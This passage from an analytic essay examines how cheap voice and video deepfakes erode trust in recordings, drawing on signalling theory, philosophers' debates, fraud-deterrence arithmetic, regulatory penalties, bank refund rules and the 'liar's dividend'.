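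They also argue that fakes can't destroy the trust they depend on. If nobody believed recordings, nobody would bother to fake them, so honest signals and fakes should settle into a balance. Biologists expect a similar balance among animals. According to *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, mimics and non-mimics can coexist in one population if mimicry stops being an advantage once it becomes common.

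This argument is sound, but the balance may leave very little trust. Suppose parents can't tell real ransom calls from fake ones and have no way to check. With the earlier figures, they gain by paying if more than about 1 percent of calls are real, so fraudsters keep joining until about 99 percent are fake. Parents then do equally well whether or not they pay, and some will stop paying. Fraudsters still break even when 2.1 percent of parents pay.

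Because the parents can't tell the calls apart, they also pay in only 2.1 percent of the real kidnappings. If the fraudster's cost per call fell from $105 to $1.05, they would pay in only 0.02 percent, while the share of fakes would stay the same. Some parents would still pay, so the signal would survive, but it would be almost no help to a real hostage. Actual families don't know these odds and are unlikely to reach this balance exactly. They can also usually check whether a kidnapping is real, and an easy, reliable check removes most of the problem.

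### Recordings as a check on what people say

*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) describes a different loss that concerns the philosopher Regina Rini. She sees recordings as a backstop for testimony, meaning what people tell one another. A recording can settle a dispute about what somebody said, and the risk of being exposed by one discourages people from lying.

On Rini's view, a recording can do this only if people can believe it without taking someone's word. Suppose a customer denies having approved a transfer by phone, and the bank plays its recording of the call. The recording used to nearly settle the matter, but now the customer can reply that the bank recorded a cloned voice. Even an accurate recording of the call may not show who was speaking, so the outcome depends on other evidence and on whom one trusts.

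Habgood-Coote replies that people who trusted recordings were always relying on groups of other people rather than on individuals. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on those who designed, made and maintained it, and someone who trusts a news photograph relies on a profession with rules. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who pointed out in 2016 that digital photographs had long been easy to manipulate, yet no catastrophe had followed, because newsrooms treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. Habgood-Coote also doubts that a backstop has to be independent of testimony, since several people's accounts can be checked against one another.

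This is a good answer for broadcasters, which have editors and a reputation to protect. It is weaker for telephone calls, because nobody checks a call before it reaches a parent, and the caller doesn't belong to a profession that could expel him. A clip that strangers forward in a group chat falls somewhere in between. Its viewers can check whether a news organisation has confirmed it, but many will already have passed it on.

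### Punishing the cheats

Animals also punish false signals. In some sparrows, a patch of dark feathers indicates a bird's rank and fighting ability. According to *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025), other sparrows may harass, fight or exclude a bird whose patch exaggerates its strength, and biologists think this stops false patches from spreading. Ground squirrels and vervet monkeys can ignore or shun individuals that often give unreliable signals. People both punish and shun liars, and through gossip they can avoid a liar they have never met.

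Such punishment works only if others discover the deception and know who did it. A sparrow carries its patch wherever it goes, but a fraudster can change his number and voice after every call. Cloning can even shift the punishment to the wrong person. If a fraudster deceives a mother in her daughter's voice, the mother will doubt her daughter's next call.

People who spread fake recordings online can also avoid blame without hiding who they are. Marsili notes that someone who reposts a false claim can say they passed it on without endorsing it. A repost may therefore persuade nearly as well as an original post, with less risk to the sender's reputation.

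Courts can impose much heavier penalties. After robocalls imitated President Biden in 2024, Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC fined the political consultant who commissioned the calls $6 million. New Hampshire also brought criminal charges against him, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The case was unusually easy to investigate because the calls were public, the consultant lived in the United States and he admitted his part in them.

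Punishment deters a fraudster only if the penalty is at least as large as what he earns, on average, before he is caught. In the earlier example of the cheating condition, he earns $1,495 from each cloned call after costs. If the police catch him once in 10,000 calls, the penalty would have to be as bad for him as losing about $15 million. If they caught him ten times as often, it would have to be as bad as losing $1.5 million, and a long prison sentence might be.

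It is unclear how often fraudsters are caught. The FBI now counts complaints that mention AI, but no government seems to publish how many cases of fraud with cloned voices end in a conviction. The American charges announced in November 2026 show that investigators can sometimes find an organised group, though prosecutors say the defendants had by then targeted thousands of companies.

Anonymous callers abroad are harder to catch. Del Mastro wired her money to Mexico, so American police would need help from Mexican phone companies, banks and police to find the man who rang her. Even when police trace a caller, they may find only a trafficking victim working in a scam centre, and arresting these victims does little to deter the organisers.

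*Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) explains that the US Constitution makes a general ban on deepfakes difficult, partly because the technology has honest uses. But fraud is a crime whatever technology the fraudster uses, so a shortage of laws is not the main obstacle.

Removing fakes from online platforms helps with some harms. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. It doesn't cover scams that use a cloned voice to ask for money, and a live phone call leaves nothing online to remove. A company that sells voice cloning can close a fraudster's account, but nobody can cut off his access to free software already on his laptop.

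Governments can more easily reach the businesses that fraudsters depend on. Lingo's $1 million settlement comes to about $251 for each of the 3,978 calls it graded wrongly. A phone company earns very little from connecting a call, so it has reason to turn away suspicious customers even if regulators catch only a small share of the bad calls. Banks have a similar incentive to stop suspicious payments. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster within the country, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost.

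The British rule doesn't cover payments abroad, and careful banks will sometimes delay an honest customer. But measures like these can work without anybody identifying the caller. In the Fideuram case, banks and authorities recovered or froze more than half of the €95 million. Recovering or freezing money lowers G, the gain in the cheating condition, even if nobody is arrested.

### When people dismiss real recordings

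Cheap fakes also help people who want to deny something real. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake. A month earlier, some people in Britain wrongly suspected that a parliamentary candidate was an AI creation. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage that liars gain from such doubts the "liar's dividend".

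A bare denial should carry little weight. A politician caught taking a bribe on tape would say the tape was fake, and so would an innocent politician whose voice had been cloned. If both are equally likely to say so, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the tape is real. Evidence about the recording should change them, such as who made it, whether there are other recordings, and whether anyone else was present. For example, thousands of people attended the Harris rally, and many took their own pictures.

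In survey experiments from the early 2020s with more than 15,000 Americans, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could win back some support by calling a true scandal misinformation. This worked when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. The experiments predate today's cheap, convincing fakes, so video may now be less effective against such denials.

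*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* discusses Rini's worry that viewers will always wonder whether an authentic video is fake. The mere possibility that a video is fake is a poor reason to reject it. If one clip in 10,000 from a particular source is fake, a viewer who believes them all will rarely be wrong. But few viewers know the rate, and a politician can dismiss a video as a deepfake without stating one.

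Diamantis and colleagues conclude that courts could cope even if fakes were free to make and no technical test could tell them from real recordings, as courts already cope with witnesses who may be lying and photographs that may be staged. Each side can question where a recording came from and whether it fits the other evidence. Diamantis and colleagues also expect jurors to become better judges of recordings, and think that a solution for courts could work outside them.

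The first part of this is persuasive, but the last is doubtful. A court has months to decide, lawyers on both sides who are paid to find weaknesses, and witnesses who risk prison if they lie, while a parent on the phone has a few minutes and hears only the caller's side. A juror can acquit because of reasonable doubt, but a parent who does nothing for the same reason may leave a real daughter in danger.

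In the earlier example, out of 1,000 callers claiming to be the daughter, 891 genuine callers and 80 impostors have the right voice. A mother who stopped believing voices altogether would avoid the 80 impostors but also turn away 891 genuine calls. If she has no other way to check, this makes sense only if believing an impostor does more than 11 times as much harm as turning her daughter away. The measured fall in trust in real speech comes from an online game, so nobody knows how many families have already become this suspicious.

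Distrust of calls would most hurt people whose genuine calls already sound suspicious. A patient who speaks through a synthetic copy of his voice may have to convince his bank that he is not a fraudster. A daughter who has lost her phone in an accident may call from a stranger's number, sound unlike herself and ask for money.
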